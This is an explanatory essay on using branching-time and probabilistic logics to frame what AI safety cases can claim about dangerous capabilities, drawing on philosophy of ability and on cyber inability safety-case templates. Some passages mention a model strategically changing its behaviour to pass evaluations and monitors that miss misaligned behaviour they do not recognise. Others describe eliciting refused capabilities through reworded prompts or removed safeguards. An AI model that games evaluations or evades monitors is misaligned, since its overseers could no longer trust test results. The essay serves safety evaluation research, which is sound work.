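# Branching-time logic and what AI safety cases should claim about dangerous capabilities

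## What "every path" and "some path" mean, and what a safety case is

Branching-time logic is a family of formal languages for describing systems that have more than one possible future. It represents those futures as branches of a tree, and has one symbol for what happens on every branch and another for what happens on at least one. Philosophers developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to think about time and free will. Computer scientists took it up around 1980 and now use it mostly to look for faults in chip designs and programs. A safety case is less formal. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have produced safety cases for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models, called "frontier" models, have recently become interested in them.

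A developer who wants to release a model has to claim something about its dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack. "It did not do so in our tests", "it cannot do so" and "it will not do so" are different claims, and evidence that is good enough for one may be nearly worthless for another. Everyday English blurs these claims, but a little notation from branching-time logic is enough to keep them apart.

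### A request and its possible outcomes

A model asked for a working attack on a company's network may refuse, try and fail, or try and succeed. This gives four states: received, refused, failed and succeeded. The letter d stands for the dangerous event, which is true only in "succeeded". Arrows lead from "received" to each of the three outcomes. If the exchange stops there, the picture is a root with three branches.

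A path is one complete way the system's future could unfold, step by step. All the paths that start from a given state form the branches of that state's computation tree.

If the user can ask again after every refusal or failure, and a success ends the exchange, the diagram gains two arrows back to "received". It still has four states, but its tree is now infinite. After ten requests, the tree has 1,024 branches on which the model has never succeeded and 1,023 on which it has. On one infinite path, the model refuses every request. Harvey Mudd College's lecture slides *Computation Tree Logic* unfold a three-state system into an infinite tree in the same way.

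The definitions are short. Emerson and Halpern (1985), in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, start from a set of states, a list of what is true in each state, and a relation that holds between two states when the system can step from one to the other. A path is a sequence of states in which each step obeys that relation, and which continues for as long as further steps exist. Four symbols then do the work:

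- F p is true of a path if p holds in at least one state on it ("at some point along the path").
- G p is true of a path if p holds in every state on it ("at every point along the path").
- A is true of a state if what follows it holds on all paths that start there.
- E is true of a state if what follows it holds on at least one path that starts there.

In computation tree logic (CTL), every F or G comes directly after an A or an E. CTL also has symbols for "at the next step" and "until". The following pairs are the ones that matter for a dangerous event.

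| Formula | In plain English | In the example with repeated requests | What one run can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF d | The dangerous event can happen | True | A run that contains d proves it |
| AF d | The dangerous event happens sooner or later, whatever path the system takes | False, since the model may refuse for ever | A complete run without d refutes it |
| AG not-d | The dangerous event never happens, on any path | False | A run that contains d refutes it |
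| EG not-d | On at least one path the dangerous event never happens | True | A complete run without d proves it |

Pairs can also be nested. AG EF d means that the dangerous event is still possible from every state the system can reach. This holds in the example, where a success is as possible after a thousand refusals in a row as it was at the start. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020), a set of course slides that reproduces textbook pages, uses a formula of the same form to express a harmless property, that a system can always return to its initial state.

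### Why "inevitably" misleads

Teachers often gloss A as "inevitably" and E as "possibly". The Harvey Mudd slides use both glosses, with AG as "inevitably always". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) likewise uses "inevitability" for truth on all possible histories. This works as long as the word governs everything that comes after it, but problems arise when a "not" is involved.

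"Inevitably, there is no harm" is AG not-d. "Harm is not inevitable" is the denial of AF d, which is equivalent to EG not-d. The two sound similar in English, but the first is the strongest of the reassuring claims and the second is the weakest. Harm from the model in the example is not inevitable, because the model might refuse every time, yet any single request might succeed. A reader who takes A to mean "inevitably" and then hears that harm "is not inevitable" could easily conclude that somebody has ruled the harm out.

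The textbook pages in Farzan's slides use a safer convention. They use "inevitable" only for AF, and read EF as "potentially", AG as "invariantly" and EG as "potentially always". For a claim that harm never happens, "never, on any path" is clumsier than "inevitably not" but harder to misread.

### What a run can prove

AG not-d is true exactly when EF d is false. AG not-d means that every path consists entirely of states without d, so it is false exactly when some path contains a state with d, which is what EF d means. Logicians call this relation duality, and it also holds between AF d and EG not-d.

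The evidence is therefore asymmetric. If testers run the model once and it produces the attack, that single path is both a witness that proves the existential claim EF d and a counterexample that refutes the universal claim AG not-d. The testers can stop as soon as d occurs, because nothing later on the path can undo it.

If the run is instead clean, the testers have watched one safe path, or at least the beginning of one. If the exchange was over, they have proved EG not-d for the system they ran. If it could have continued, they have only made EG not-d look likely. Either way, the passed test bears on whether harm is inevitable, which few people believed anyway. It leaves open whether any path leads to harm (EF d). More clean runs leave this open too, unless together they cover every path in the tree.

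Tests will never cover every path a language model can take. Such a model writes by choosing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers to a single question. Many runs without d can still support a useful statistical estimate of how often d occurs under the test conditions, but that is a different kind of claim from one about every path. Plain CTL cannot express such an estimate because it doesn't assign probabilities to branches. It treats a path that the system takes once in a trillion runs the same as the most common one. Other versions of the logic add probabilities, or describe what an agent has a strategy to bring about instead of what is merely possible.

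Universal claims can still be proved, and engineers routinely do so without examining runs. Their method relies on an equivalence that Emerson and Halpern list among their basic lemmas: EF d holds in a state exactly when d already holds there, or when the system can step from there to a state in which EF d holds. A program called a model checker (the "model" is the diagram of states and arrows, not a machine-learning model) can therefore work backwards from the danger. It collects the states where d is true, then repeatedly adds every state with an arrow into the collection until there are no more to add. EF d is then true in the states inside the collection, and AG not-d is true in all the states outside it.

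In the example, the collection starts with "succeeded" and adds "received" because an arrow leads from "received" to "succeeded". It then adds "refused" and "failed", because a user can ask again after either, and ends with all four states. Without the arrow from "received" to "succeeded", the collection never grows, so AG not-d holds at "received". This result covers infinitely many paths and doesn't require running the system. The method is also fast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the formula and the size of the system.

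The proof requires the complete diagram. If an engineer leaves out an arrow, the proof is still valid, but it describes a different system. A chip's designers can write the complete diagram down, at least in principle. No one has such a diagram for a frontier model in open-ended use, so developers rely on runs of the model instead.

Even a perfect record of a system's runs would not show which continuations were possible at each point. Farzan's slides include two drinks machines that both take a coin and then deliver either soda or beer, without letting the customer choose. In one machine, both drinks are still possible after the coin has gone in. The other blocks one of its two buttons as soon as the customer pays, so only one drink remains possible. A log of payments and drinks would contain exactly the same sequences for both machines. Linear-time logic treats a system as its set of sequences,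 so it has no formula that distinguishes them. CTL can distinguish them with a formula saying that, after payment, the machine can reach a state from which soda is possible next and beer is also possible next. Two AI deployments could differ in the same way. Their logs might match even though a harmful continuation is still possible in only one of them when an attacker types the next message.

### From Prior's tenses to model checking

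The puzzle behind branching-time logic goes back to Aristotle, who asked whether "there will be a sea-fight tomorrow" is already true or false today. Arthur Prior, the founder of modern temporal logic, took up the question in the 1950s and built a formal logic of tenses around it. In September 1958 Saul Kripke, then seventeen, wrote to Prior and suggested drawing an undetermined future as a tree, with each moment branching into the moments that could follow it. Prior later developed two theories of branching time and named them after the thinkers whose views they seemed to fit.

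The theories named after Charles Sanders Peirce and William of Ockham differ over the word "will". On Peirce's, an event will happen only if it happens on every path from now, so "will" means the same as AF. On Ockham's, a statement about the future is true or false relative to one particular path, such as the path events will actually follow, so it can be true that an event will happen without being true that it must.

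This distinction affects what an AI developer's safety assurance means. In Ockham's sense, "the model will not cause a catastrophe" is a prediction about the one future that comes about. It may turn out true by luck, even if a catastrophe was possible (EF d). In Peirce's sense, "it will always be the case that there is no catastrophe" means that no possible future contains one (AG not-d). But "it is not the case that a catastrophe will happen", also in Peirce's sense, means only that at least one possible future avoids catastrophe (EG not-d). A reader would have to ask which of these the company meant.

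Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson proposed CTL in 1981 by adding an "until" operator to a slightly earlier branching-time logic by Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli. They used it to work out how the parts of a concurrent program should coordinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes CTL as the computational variant of Prior's Peircean theory. Its Ockhamist counterpart is CTL*, which can express more but takes much more computation to check. Clarke and Emerson then applied the idea to model checking, as did Queille and Sifakis independently, with a slightly different logic. CTL became widely used in model checking because checking it takes so little computation.

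### What a safety case contains

The general definition of a safety case has changed little as it has moved between industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition, in which a safety case is an argument, set out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting and use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives nearly the same definition, in which the argument must be "defensible" and the system "acceptably safe".

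Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where operators used to show that their plant was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave nobody a reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue for an outcome, that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe in them, and that critics accuse them of creating false assurance.

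Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components, and sketch each of them for an imaginary frontier model.

The scope specifies the system, safeguards, users and time period for which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year's worth of improvement in prompts and surrounding software and for a certain amount of further training. It expires once improvements exceed these buffers, and the developer must then write a new case.

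The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the annual probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or higher.

The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and connect those claims to the facts. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to rely mostly on inability arguments, in which the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause the harm even if it tries. Once models are strong enough to cause the harm, a developer has to argue something else, for example that control measures would stop it or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it.

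The evidence is whatever supports the smaller claims, such as test results, expert judgement, forecasts and, where they exist, mathematical proofs. Buhl and colleagues note that claims in a safety case are rarely proven, and that later findings can override the reasons for believing them.

Buhl and colleagues do not use temporal logic, but their components translate into it fairly well. The scope selects the tree of deployment paths, meaning those open to the system as released, with its safeguards and permitted users. The objectives state what must be true of those paths. A limit of one in ten million a year, however, is neither an A claim nor an E claim. It is weaker than AG not-d, since it allows dangerous paths as long as the system is unlikely enough to take them, and far stronger than EG not-d. The quantifiers reappear one level down, in claims about capability such as "The model cannot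 do this, even if it tries", which has the form of a claim about every path.

### Capability tests and the state of practice

The usual evidence for such a claim is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Researchers give a model tasks that stand in for steps towards serious harm, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and score how far it gets. Developers compare the scores with capability thresholds, the levels at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI does this under its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. It chooses which capabilities to track, defines thresholds for them and evaluates its models.

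A model may do badly on a task only because it had a poor prompt or lacked a tool. Testers therefore try to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. They may rewrite the prompts, supply software, train the model further on the task (fine-tuning) or remove its safeguards. These methods open up elicitation paths, which are a different set from the deployment paths. A success that testers reach only after removing the safeguards proves that some elicitation path is dangerous, but it does not show that a member of the public could reach the same result. A clean result has the same limits as any other clean run. Buhl and colleagues also worry that a model may change its behaviour strategically in order to pass, in which case testers could infer little from the safe paths they saw about how the model behaves elsewhere. In 2024 they nevertheless thought it plausible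 that the available techniques were adequate for the systems of the day, while acknowledging significant disagreement among experts about whether the evaluations were valid.

The practice of writing AI safety cases is still at an early stage. Buhl and colleagues urged developers to start immediately, partly because nobody would work out a method without trying, but warned decision-makers not to rely on the results until the methods were more robust. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue for the approach on behalf of the UK's AI Security Institute and also list open questions about method and implementation. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues still called the debate "nascent".

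OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, is the clearest recent statement from a developer. It says that structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. But OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" that it was building towards, and doubted that they could easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

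*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedures that come with this. Another staff member looks for flaws in the safety argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem threatens to invalidate the argument, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. If no one acknowledges a priority alert from the monitoring system in time, the training run pauses automatically.

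That last rule can be written neatly in CTL. Without the deadline, it is AG(alert → AF(acknowledged or paused)). This means that at every point on every path, if there is an alert, then whatever happens next, either somebody eventually acknowledges it or the run pauses. OpenAI can make this universal claim true by building the pause into its own software, without finding out anything about what the model is capable of. However, the rule requires action only after an alert. The monitors' task is described as catching known types of misaligned behaviour, and on a path where the model does something that no monitor recognises, the rule is satisfied and the run continues.

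## The darts player and the pack of cards: whether "some path" captures what a model can do

Safety cases, especially inability arguments, depend heavily on the word "can". The obvious way to write "the model can do d" in CTL is EF d, which means that some path leads to d. Many philosophers have treated human ability similarly. Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 1*, the opening notes for a New York University seminar on ability, quotes David Lewis's 1976 version of this view. For Lewis, something can happen if it is compatible with the relevant facts, and context determines which facts those are. Nothing about his larynx or nervous system ruled out his speaking Finnish, so in one sense he could speak it and an ape could not. But he had never learned Finnish, and if that counted as relevant, he couldn't speak it either.

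In the mid-1970s the British philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that ability is not a kind of possibility, whichever facts one chooses. His two best-known examples involve a dartboard and a pack of cards, and both pose problems for EF.

### Kenny's two objections

If ability were just possibility, anyone who did something would have the ability to do it, because whatever happens is possible. Kenny's counterexample is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not do it again. Kenny also used his own spelling as an example. He could never remember whether "seize" was an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and half the time he spelled the word correctly without being able to spell it. Mandelkern complicates this with the case of Susie, who hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws. Many people would hesitate to say that she can hit it,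 but "she cannot hit it" also sounds wrong, because her next throw might hit it.

The pack of cards concerns a different principle: if it is possible that p or q, then p is possible or q is possible. Ability does not seem to work like this. Offered a pack of cards, Kenny could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, since any card would do, but he could not pick out a red card on request, or a black one. Similarly, a player may be sure of hitting the dartboard without being sure of hitting the top half, or the bottom half, when told to.

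The cards example is a stronger objection to the possibility view than the darts example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* explains, a defender of the view can answer the darts example by adopting a weaker logic, K, in which what is actual need not count as possible. This does not help with the cards, because the principle about "or" is provable even in K, the weakest of the standard systems.

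EF fails both tests. If d occurs on one path, however improbable, EF d is true at the start of that path, so a single lucky throw is enough. Moving to K doesn't avoid this, because F covers the present state as well as later ones, so anything true now satisfies EF. In the card case, if EF (p or q) holds, some path reaches a state where p or q is true. At least one of the two is true in that state, so the same path makes EF p or EF q true. The converse also holds, so EF (p or q) is equivalent to "EF p or EF q". For the pack, EF "picks a red card" and EF "picks a black card" are both true.

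Kenny also objected that in standard logics of possibility, whatever could become possible is already possible. He pointed out that someone who could learn German in three years of classes should not claim to speak it when applying for a job in a German department. CTL allows this inference because EF EF d is equivalent to EF d. If the computation tree includes further training, a model that could acquire a dangerous skill after a month of training satisfies EF d today.

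EF d still correctly expresses that the dangerous event can happen, but it is a mistake to read it as a statement about what the model is able to do.

### Why EF is true of every model

For language models the darts problem takes an extreme form. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: a token with score z receives a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Since e raised to any finite power is greater than zero, every token has a positive probability whenever T is above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. So if the software samples from the full vocabulary, any text that fits within the length limit has some chance of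 appearing in answer to any prompt. (Rounding on real hardware can turn the tiniest probabilities into exact zeros, but that is an accident of the arithmetic.)

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin make this argument without relying on training. They imagine a system called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM could produce anything a real language model produces, but they argue that very few claims about its abilities are true. If that vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the chance of UNIFORM writing one particular 100-token program is about 1 in 10^470.

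If d is "outputs this text", then EF d is true and AG not-d is false for UNIFORM, an untrained network, and the best frontier model. A developer who claimed AG not-d for a fully sampled model would therefore be wrong. A critic would learn nothing about the model by proving EF d.

At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so each prompt has exactly one continuation. Whether EF d holds then depends on what the model has learned, at least for a fixed prompt. But users choose their prompts, and they can get a capable model to output almost any text by pasting it in and asking for a copy. So d is worth testing only if it is something a user cannot supply in advance, such as "breaks into this network".

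Most software uses something between these extremes. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both give every other token a probability of zero and scale up the probabilities of the tokens they keep. This removes branches from the tree, so EF d can be false and AG not-d true. However, the result then depends on the sampling setting as well as on the model. Raising k from 40 to 50 restores some of the missing branches without changing the weights, and anyone running the model on their own computer can turn the truncation off. For reasons like these, Harding and Sharadin count the sampling method among the background conditions of a test rather than as part of the model.

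Researchers can also truncate the analysis without changing how the model samples. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this for several small models in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. Starting from a short prompt, they kept the most probable tokens at each step until those tokens covered a chosen share of the probability, often 80% or 90%, or reached a maximum number. They sent the remaining probability to a dead-end state. A model checker then computed the chance of reaching a given kind of text. After the words "Lolita, light of my life," the chance of closely matching the novel over the next five tokens was 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B. For some other queries, such as one about gendered words, the computed chance was zero to four decimal places.

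A zero of this kind is much weaker than a zero produced by top-k sampling, because the model can still take the branches that the analysts left out. If the analysis covers 80% of the probability at each step, up to 67% can end up in branches that nobody has checked after five steps. The computed chance of reaching d is therefore best read as a minimum. The method also takes a lot of computing. Analyzing five tokens from Mistral-7B required about 255,000 states and some 13 hours.

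### From paths to strategies

An obvious response to the darts player is to require a guarantee, as Mark Brown did in *On the logic of ability* (1988). He grouped possible worlds into clusters. The simplest way to picture a cluster is as all the ways things might turn out if the agent takes a certain action. An agent can bring about p if p is true at every world in at least one relevant cluster. "Can" then combines an E with an A, because some action must lead to p however things turn out.

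This gives the answers Kenny wanted. The hopeless player cannot hit the bull, because throwing a dart has many outcomes and most of them are misses. For someone facing a shuffled pack, taking the top card could produce a red card or a black one. Every outcome satisfies "red or black", but not every outcome satisfies "red", nor does every outcome satisfy "black".

Brown's condition requires a guarantee, which is too strict a test for a language model. If each prompt is an action, its outcomes are all the texts that the model might produce in reply. Under full sampling, the model might produce any text, including gibberish, so no prompt guarantees a working attack. The condition therefore makes every sampled model capable of almost nothing. EF has the opposite problem, because it makes every model capable of everything. Brown's condition is also too strict for people, since an expert who hits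 the bull nine times in ten has no guarantee of hitting it.

Brown's idea also covers only one action at a time, whereas an attacker can try something, look at the reply and adapt. The logic in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) handles this by replacing A and E with a quantifier over strategies, which are rules for what to do in each situation that might arise. The formula ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F d can be read as a game between the user and an opponent who makes all the other choices, including those of the model and the safeguards. The formula is true if the user has a strategy that reaches d whatever the opponent does.

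A and E are the two extreme cases, with no players inside the brackets for A and every player inside them for E. EF d is true if the user, the model, the safeguards and the security staff could bring about d by all working together. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility" and contrast it with "adversarial possibility", where one party can reach its goal without anybody's help. A company that relies on safeguards would like to establish ⟨⟨safeguards⟩⟩G not-d, meaning that the safeguards can keep d from ever happening, whatever the user and the model do. The denial of ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F d is a weaker assurance, because it means only that the user cannot force d, and d might still happen by luck.

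In basic alternating-time logic, every player sees the complete state of the game, including the faces of the cards, and so can pick a red one at will. To get Kenny's answer, the logic has to require the player to make the same choice in situations that look the same to them. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) uses a version of the logic in which a strategy counts only if it works on all the paths that the players consider possible. One of its examples has two agents who do not know how to ensure a collision, even if they want one. Partial information also makes formulas harder to check. Alur and colleagues can check a formula in time proportional to the size of the system and the length of the formula when players see everything, but they show that no algorithm can check formulas in general when players have partial information.

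A user's knowledge matters in practice, because a prompt that gets past a model's training may exist without anybody having found it. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes Maisy, who is standing in front of a safe and does not know the combination. She can dial the ten digits that would open it, so she can open the safe in what Schwarz calls the "effective" sense, but not in the "transparent" sense, which roughly requires that she could do it simply by deciding to. Similarly, any user who can type has the effective ability to enter a working prompt. Once someone posts the prompt online, many users have the transparent ability too, although the model has not changed.

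Schwarz uses this distinction to defend the possibility view against Kenny. "Can" still means that the act happens in some possible world, but context may exclude worlds in which it happens by luck. If the pack is face down, there are worlds in which someone knowingly picks a card that is red or black, but none in which someone knowingly picks a red one. A defender of EF could similarly redefine d as "the model produces a working attack, and not by luck". That seems legitimate, but a language model samples every word it writes, so someone would have to specify how much luck is too much, most naturally as a probability.

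### A definition with a budget and a threshold

Alternating-time logic has no probabilities, so the random sampling has to be counted as part of either the user's side or the opposing side. Counting it with the user brings back the problem with EF, and counting it with the opponent brings back the problem with Brown's guarantee. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) avoids both problems by replacing A and E with a bound on probability. The formula P≥0.01(F d) is true if the chance of reaching d is at least 1%. Gross and colleagues use PCTL for their queries, with a fixed prompt and no choices left for anyone to make.

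A more realistic system has steps where a user chooses and steps where chance decides. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. Once a strategy settles every choice, only chance is left, and F d has a definite probability. A definition of capability then follows:

- The capability is present if at least one strategy within budget b reaches d with probability at least t.
- The capability is absent if every strategy within budget b reaches d with probability below t.

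The budget covers everything the person choosing the strategy may use, such as attempts, money, expert time, tools or extra training, and it should also include what that person knows. The threshold t is the smallest chance of success that counts. The definition combines parts of all three repairs but doesn't appear in this form in any of the works above. The most similar proposal in philosophy may be Romy Jaster's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which understands abilities in terms of the proportion of cases in which agents succeed in doing what they intend.

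The two halves of the definition are exact opposites, as EF d and AG not-d are, but the evidence for them is different. A single success proves EF d but not that the capability is present, because it may have been a fluke. To prove presence, testers need one strategy and enough runs to show that its success rate reaches t, while proving absence requires showing that the rate is below t for every strategy within the budget, including those nobody has thought of.

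Whether the people in Kenny's examples have a capability depends on b and t, which seems right. With one throw and a threshold of 50%, Susie cannot hit the bullseye. With a thousand throws, her chance of hitting it at least once is about 63%, so she can hit it at least once in an afternoon. A person who may take one card has a 50% chance of a red one and a 100% chance of a red or black one. At a threshold of 90%, this person can pick "red or black" but neither colour on request, as Kenny said. With four cards, the chance that at least one is red rises to 94%, so the person can get a red card.

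Because the principle about "or" fails for claims with a threshold, a safety case has to set its threshold for the harm as a whole. Suppose that the threshold t is 1%, and that a single attempt may produce a working attack by any one of ten techniques, each with a probability of 0.2% and never two at once. A developer who assesses the techniques separately finds each of them below the threshold, but the probability that some attack works is 2%. Claims about paths do not have this problem, because if no path leads to a working attack by any of the ten techniques, no path leads to an attack.

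### An example with two prompts

Suppose a user can choose between a plain request for an attack and a reworded version. The plain request never works, because truncated sampling leaves only refusals, but the reworded one works 1% of the time. Each attempt is independent, and the user can tell when one has succeeded.

In CTL, EF d is true because the second prompt is available. In alternating-time logic, ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F d is false because the model might fail every time. Neither result would change if the 1% chance of success were 99% or one in a trillion. Under the definition with a budget, the result depends on this probability. With one attempt, the best strategy is to send the reworded request, so the capability is present at a threshold of 1% and absent at 5%. With n attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^n.

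| Attempts | Plain request only | Reworded request only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 63.4% | 39.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 95.1% | 77.9% |

The last column is for a user who has both prompts but does not know which one works. Each further try with the same prompt adds slightly less to the chance of success than the one before, so without other clues the user does best to split the attempts equally. At a threshold of 50%, this user needs 138 attempts, whereas a user who knows the right prompt needs 69. If the company blocks accounts after 100 attempts, the capability is present only for the user who knows the right prompt.

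A test that gave both prompts equal weight would give a success rate of 0.5%. That is the rate for a user who picks a prompt by tossing a coin, but an attacker who knows which prompt works better would use that one. The definition therefore uses the best strategy instead of the average one, and the ordinary meaning of "can" supports this. Schwarz observes that Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in under ten seconds, even though he needed rather special conditions to do it and could not have done it just after waking up or on a plane.

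The assumption that the user can recognise success also matters. An attacker can run attack code and see whether it works. Someone with a thousand recipes for a dangerous chemical, one of them correct, may have no safe way of finding out which. In that case the budget should include the effort and risk of checking, and a 1% success rate may be of little use.

### Success when the model "tries"

The definition treats a refusal and an incompetent attempt alike, since neither reaches d. Harding and Sharadin (2024) separate them by adapting the conditional analysis, an old idea in philosophy that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their version, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They count a model as trying to do a task when that is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that models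 have intentions.

They suggest a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" An evaluator can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then reword the original question, which should leave the answer at 57. A model that has been adding will pass both checks. A model whose prompt began with "Whatever I ask, output 57" would also answer the original question correctly, but it would fail the first check. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest. The conclusion becomes less reliable as fewer outputs remain.

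Suppose two models each produce a working attack once in a hundred requests. One refuses 99 times and succeeds the one time it tries, while the other tries every time and usually fails. Given one ordinary request, they have the same chance of reaching d. But a prompt that stopped the refusals would raise the first model's success rate to nearly 100% and leave the second's at 1%. Harding and Sharadin would say that only the first has the capability. They think that, in most cases, training on human preferences makes a model less likely to try harmful tasks without making it worse at them. A perfect filter on the model's outputs would also leave its general ability intact, although the model and filter together would lack that ability.

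Conditional analyses have well-known problems. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so he seems unable to take one even though the conditional is true. There are also counterexamples in the other direction. A good golfer who misses an easy putt had the ability to sink it, although it is false that she would succeed if she tried. The word "reliably" solves the problem with the golfer, but not the one with Lehrer's man.

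Harding and Sharadin recognise that an AI model could be in the same position as Lehrer's man. If training worked so well that a model would never try to write hate speech, whatever anyone typed, it would be natural to say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest that their account could be amended to require a suitable action to be "practically available" to the model, with availability measured by how probable the relevant outputs are. This would bring their account closer to the definition with a threshold, because the chance that the model tries would matter again.

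Christopher Peacocke similarly proposes that the possibility of trying must be "close", meaning that one cannot reasonably rely on the person not trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the aversion might be a passing mood. The person could then easily have tried, though they are still unable to take the sweet while the mood lasts. This is a fair objection to a theory of human ability, but someone assessing a model should probably side with Peacocke, because they cannot rely on a refusal that the next prompt might undo.

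A safety case can use the definition with a budget and threshold to judge whether people with given resources are likely enough to reach d. It can use the success rate among genuine attempts to roughly estimate how much worse things could get if someone found a way around the refusals.

### Whether one success is enough

A natural objection to this concern about luck is that, although a darts player who hits the bull once is still a bad darts player, a catastrophe that a model helps to cause is just as bad for the victims whether or not the model could do it again. Harding and Sharadin accept part of this in a footnote, where they say that for some harmful capabilities a single situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern, so the required reliability depends on the capability.

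The objection is a good reason for a very low threshold, but not for a threshold of "any chance at all", which would bring back EF and the conclusion that UNIFORM is as dangerous as any other model. A very low threshold avoids that conclusion. For example, Buhl and colleagues' limit for an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year. This limit has to cover all users' attempts together, since it does not matter which user succeeds. If users make a million serious attempts a year, and each success would cause such an event, the chance of success per attempt must be no more than about 1 in 10^13. UNIFORM easily meets even this standard. If 10^100 different 100-token programs would work, its chance of writing one of them would still be 1 in 10^370.

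With thresholds this low, a single success in testing is close to conclusive. If the true chance were below 1 in 10^13, testers would have less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of seeing even one success in a thousand runs. Kenny similarly thought that one performance could establish an ability if the task was hard enough to rule out luck, and his example was pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. So if testers see a model carry out a catastrophic attack once, using only what its users will have, the developer should conclude that the capability is present. A thousand failures would be far too few to show that the chance is below 1 in 10^13.

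## The cyber inability template: a claim about every path built from failed tests

To show that a capability is absent, a developer has to show that every strategy within a budget fails, and usually has only failed attempts as evidence. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out claim by claim how such an argument could go for cyberattacks. They use an imaginary system and call the template a proof of concept, but the AI Security Institute's commentary on it, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, points out that people implicitly rely on the same argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

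Goemans and colleagues write in ordinary English, not temporal logic, so any quantifier attached to their claims is an interpretation.

### From the top claim to a test score

The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues repeatedly break it into narrower claims until a test result can support each one directly. Each breakdown comes with a side-claim, the assumption that the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one.

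| Step | What the claim covers | What the developer examines |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | All cyberattacks | Conventional attacks by testing, novel ones by monitoring after release |
| Risk models | All combinations of attacker, method and target | The easiest combinations |
| Proxy tasks | All the real work that an attack involves | Two sets of hacking exercises |
| Settings | All realistic ways of using the model | A few test set-ups |
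| Runs | Everything the model could do in a given setting | The runs that took place |

The claim about conventional attacks is universal. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) quotes the claim that, even without safeguards, the system "would not uplift threat actors using conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting". "Uplift" means raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled type of attacker.

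Goemans and colleagues treat it as a logical truth that every attack is either conventional or novel, because the two are opposites, but their definitions don't quite support this. They define a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood and currently observed techniques, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities and unknown methods. An attack using a technique that researchers have described in print but nobody has yet used would be neither.

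A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The strongest of the seven types of attacker are states that spend between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation lasting years. These descriptions serve as the budget in the earlier definition of capability. They also suggest a sensible reading of the claim, that no strategy within an attacker's budget succeeds with a probability of at least t.

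Developers need not test every combination. Goemans and colleagues ask them to evaluate at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a concern in the other risk models. This assumes that risk models have the same order of difficulty for everyone, which seems doubtful. A model might supply the one piece an expert lacks and still be useless to a beginner who lacks all of them.

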